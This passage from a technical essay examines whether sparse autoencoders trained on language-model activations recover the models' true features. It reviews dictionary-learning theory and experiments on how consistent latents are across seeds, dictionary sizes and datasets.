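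Published autoencoders commonly use about 50 to 300 active latents. The lower end is within the generous limit, while the upper end exceeds it by a factor of 3.3 to 4.7. Choosing fewer active latents does not make the theorem apply, because its s is the number of features actually active, which the researcher does not control.

The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Nonzero coefficients must average to zero so that the cross terms in a dot product cancel. Autoencoder latents are nonnegative, so the cross terms add up within a cluster of related directions. If two tokens each have ten features from a cluster with cosines of 0.28, and share none of them, their dot product is still about 28. Taking differences between random pairs of activations restores the symmetry but roughly doubles the number of active features.

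Arora and colleagues also limit how often features fire together, to at most a constant factor times the rate under independence. If a child feature fires only when its parent does, and the parent fires on 1% of tokens, the two fire together 100 times as often as they would if they were independent. A second theorem in the paper allows more co-firing but only about d^{1/4} active features, which is 8 at d = 4,096.

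*A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013) reached the same d^{1/4} limit with a related method. The method takes two similar samples, collects all the samples similar to both, and checks whether nearly all random pairs in that collection are also similar. If the two original samples share exactly one feature, the collection passes the check and its top singular vector approximates that feature's direction. This version needs fewer samples, and it also doesn't cap the dictionary size at a power of the width.

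Sum-of-squares methods have the opposite trade-off. The method of Barak and colleagues gets past the √d barrier without assuming incoherence and can handle a small constant fraction of all features being active, but it needs the dictionary size to be a constant multiple of the width. Anandkumar and colleagues note that the method can handle larger dictionaries if fewer features are active.

Ma and colleagues improved the running time to polynomial, but it still rises steeply with m/d. Their method uses moments of order k, where k is proportional to log(m/d)/η, and about d^k samples to recover directions with an error of about √η. A million features at d = 4,096 gives an m/d of about 244. With the hidden constants set to 1 and an error of 0.3, k is about 55 and the method needs around 10^199 samples. It also requires the co-firing measure τ to be below roughly k^{−k}, or 10^−95. For independent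 on/off features, τ equals the firing rate, which is about 0.0001 here.

None of these theorems covers a dictionary hundreds of times wider than the activation space, with 50 to 300 active features that are nonnegative and hierarchically related. They also apply to algorithms other than gradient descent on an autoencoder. Arora and colleagues observe that the standard heuristics often work in practice, though nobody could prove that they should.

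### Agreement between training runs

Avoiding the tensor limit does not mean training finds the right directions. One basic test is to train several autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values. If each one recovers the model's features, they should all find the same directions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between random seeds. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders with the same sparsity.

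In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for each latent. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but few latents were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

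The reconstruction depended mostly on stable latents. Removing some of them damaged it much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose explanations more often described phrases and broader meanings.

Together, the unstable latents occupied a lower-dimensional part of the space than the stable ones, and this part was similar from run to run, so they were not random noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial features confined to a low-dimensional subspace. The autoencoders found the subspace but not the individual directions. The exam-score table was similarly ambiguous because it determined a subspace but not the abilities within it.

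Agreement also depends strongly on how many latents are active. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three seeds at each of three settings on Pythia-70m, a small open model with width 512. Every dictionary had 8,192 latents, and a latent counted as stable only if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, the results were:

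| Active latents | Multiple of √d | Latents that fire regularly | Stable, as a share of all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.8 | 97% | 64% |
| 128 | 5.7 | 89% | 56% |
| 256 | 11.3 | 21% | 3% |

Dead latents explain only part of the collapse at 256, because just 16% of the latents that still fired were stable.

The dictionary size is 0.71 times d^{3/2} in every row, so this ratio cannot explain the change from 64% to 3%. Gerasimov's team used a dictionary size of 0.77 times d^{3/2}, and Paulo and Belrose used 0.5 times. Training can therefore give inconsistent results even when the dictionary size is below d^{3/2}.

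Clusters mislead tensor power iteration, but Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours were more likely to be stable than isolated ones, although they had expected the reverse. Such a latent could be matched by accident to a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they also compared when the latents fired. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 over the same tokens, while second-best matches had 0.03 or less.

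The agreement may be somewhat inflated. The runs used the same data in the same order, which probably makes their latents easier to match. The 0.7 threshold is also low enough that a parent's latent can match an equal mixture of parent and child.

### Agreement across dictionary sizes and datasets

Changing the dictionary size or the training text is a harder test than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues found 70% persistence for 4,096-latent dictionaries when they compared directions, but 60% for one embedding model and 66% for the other when they matched latents by when they fired.

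When dictionaries of 16,384 latents were trained on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it, between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. For principal component analysis on the same data, the median match was 1% and the highest was 15%. Similar statistics in the two collections therefore cannot account for most of the agreement between dictionaries.

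Some latents in the smaller dictionaries were mixtures. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The 131,072-latent dictionary had separate latents for these meanings, and a weighted sum of their directions was close to the direction of the smaller dictionary's latent. Peng and colleagues used the larger dictionary as a stand-in for the true features, so the example shows that mixtures can separate as dictionaries grow, but not that the larger dictionary is free of them.

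### Tests with known features

Artificial data allow a direct check. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 768-dimensional data from 4,096 random directions, with 40 active at a time. The dictionary size is only 0.19 times d^{3/2}, but the number of active features is 1.4 times √d. Standard TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents did badly, with an average cosine of 0.606 between directions from two runs after the closest possible pairing.

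Much of this failure occurred because the data's coefficients could be positive or negative, but a standard TopK latent can only be positive. Representing both signs takes two latents per direction, so the autoencoder had half as many latents as it needed. Allowing negative activations raised the average cosine to 0.935. Replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step one and adding a penalty on interfering directions raised it to 0.999, with almost no reconstruction error.

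Such close agreement with almost no error strongly suggests that the runs found the true directions, although Nelson's team measured agreement between runs. If they did, gradient descent succeeded beyond the √d limit of the clustering theorems, so that limit, like d^{3/2}, is not a ceiling for autoencoders. When the true directions were clustered instead of uniformly random, the best result fell to 0.932.

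The improvements did not carry over to a language model. On activations from Pythia-160M, which also has width 768, the standard design scored 0.813 and the version with the five-step encoder scored 0.797, even though the five-step version had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson's team attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of optimisation.

This setup could test the rank thresholds. At a width of 768, d^{3/2} is 21,283, and the decomposition stops being unique at rank 98,688. Repeating the experiment with 131,072 random directions and the same 40 active features would exceed both thresholds. Near-perfect recovery there would show that gradient training can find directions that the third-order tensor does not determine.

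Other tests show that a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the true one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested autoencoders on 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with correlated firing and 11 features active on average. Rank cannot cause errors here, since there are fewer features than dimensions. With 11 latents per input, the autoencoder learned every feature. With only five, it mixed correlated features and had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, also limited to five latents, had an error of 4.88.

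Better optimisation would make this problem worse. In a smaller example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at the true dictionary with an average of 1.8 active latents instead of the correct 2, and training moved away from it. They prove that the true dictionary is not a local minimum when the number of active latents is too low. Having too many active latents also causes mixing, though many latents stay correct. They conclude that most autoencoders in use have too few active latents.

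Input scaling also affects how well an autoencoder recovers features. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, generated data from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, two active at a time. Autoencoders trained in the original coordinates recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.84. Stretching the axes unequally, by factors differing by up to 100, reduced this to 0.50. An exact tensor decomposition would be unaffected, because stretching the data stretches the recovered directions in the same way and leaves the rank unchanged. Residual streams often have very uneven variance, so scaling could affect which features an autoencoder finds.

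### When two runs must agree

The experiments leave open whether there are conditions under which agreement is guaranteed. Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders must have nearly the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign, if both satisfy four conditions:

- They reconstruct almost every activation with a small error.
- Among the latents active on either of two tokens, no combination comes close to cancelling out.
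- Any latent can be the only one that two tokens share, and any two latents can appear on separate tokens that share nothing.
- The strengths of the active latents vary freely.

The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem sets no separate limit on dictionary size, so it can apply on either side of a rank threshold.

Real dictionaries fall well short of the first two conditions. For the first, the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Nelson's team measured the second with a quantity that is zero when the active directions are perpendicular. It was 0.183 for standard autoencoders on Pythia-160M, so the squared length of a combination typically differs from its expected value by about 43% along the principal axes.

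A correct pair of features violates the third condition when one feature implies the other. If "golden retriever" implies "dog", any two tokens that share the first feature also share the second. An autoencoder that merges "dog" into the "golden retriever" latent, and turns off the separate "dog" latent when "golden retriever" is present, can satisfy the condition. The theorem could then guarantee that two runs agree on the merged directions. This is consistent with Nelson and colleagues' definition of identifiability, which requires agreement between runs and doesn't refer to a true set of features.

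They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. In two standard runs on Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average cosine of 0.813, but the sets of latents active on the same input overlapped by only 40%.

### How much a large dictionary recovers

The best argument for partial recovery combines several findings. Most GPT-2 latents reappear when training is repeated with a new seed, and these stable latents account for most of the reconstruction. Most directions in the smaller embedding-model dictionaries also appear in larger ones, and a substantial share reappear when the training text changes. In tests where the true features are known, training can recover them almost perfectly if the settings fit the data. An arbitrary division of the space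 would be unlikely to produce all these results. Peng and colleagues' theory offers an explanation for the pattern, predicting that dictionaries recover the most common features first.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates, and built new dictionaries from the ones most likely to reappear across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Seed-dependent latents are therefore largely unnecessary for reconstruction, which makes it more plausible that the stable ones reflect the model.

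The main objection is that repeated runs can make the same mistake. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that several familiar oddities follow from the training objective. Suppose a parent feature has direction u, and a child feature with perpendicular direction v fires only when the parent does, both with strength 1. When both are active, the correct dictionary has a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent in the direction u + v reconstructs the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Because the child never appears alone, using the merged latent doesn't increase the loss on other inputs. Every well-optimised run should make this replacement, so agreement between seeds cannot detect the error.

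Dorrell's general result is that no optimal latent fires only when another latent is firing. An optimal dictionary therefore omits strict hierarchies among features, even if the model uses them. Peng and colleagues find that parent latents return in their largest dictionaries, but their objective caps the number of active latents instead of penalising the sum of their activations. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the training method.

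Dorrell also shows that when a dictionary is extremely wide, the optimum has a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data. The proof uses about N²/2 latents for N activations, or 5 × 10^17 for a billion tokens. No real dictionary comes near that size, but the result means the objective does not by itself limit the number of latents to the model's true number of features.

Evidence for recovery is also weakest for the latents that push the largest dictionaries past the thresholds. The agreement tests above stop at about 131,000 latents, and the millions of additional latents in the Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries mostly represent rarer concepts. In GPT-2, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But frequency is only a modest predictor of stability. In the Pythia-70m runs, a random stable latent fired more often than a random unstable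 one 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Rare latents are also trained on fewer examples. After 50 million tokens, the average latent in the 64-active Pythia-70m runs had fired about 390,000 times. Of the regularly firing latents that matched in both other runs or in neither, only 15% were stable at that point, compared with 76% after a billion tokens. A concept found once in 12 million tokens would appear about 3,300 times in the 40 billion tokens of the GPT-4 run. The two training setups differ too much to predict one run's stability directly from the other's, but stability measured on common latents in small dictionaries is weak evidence about the stability of latents this rare.
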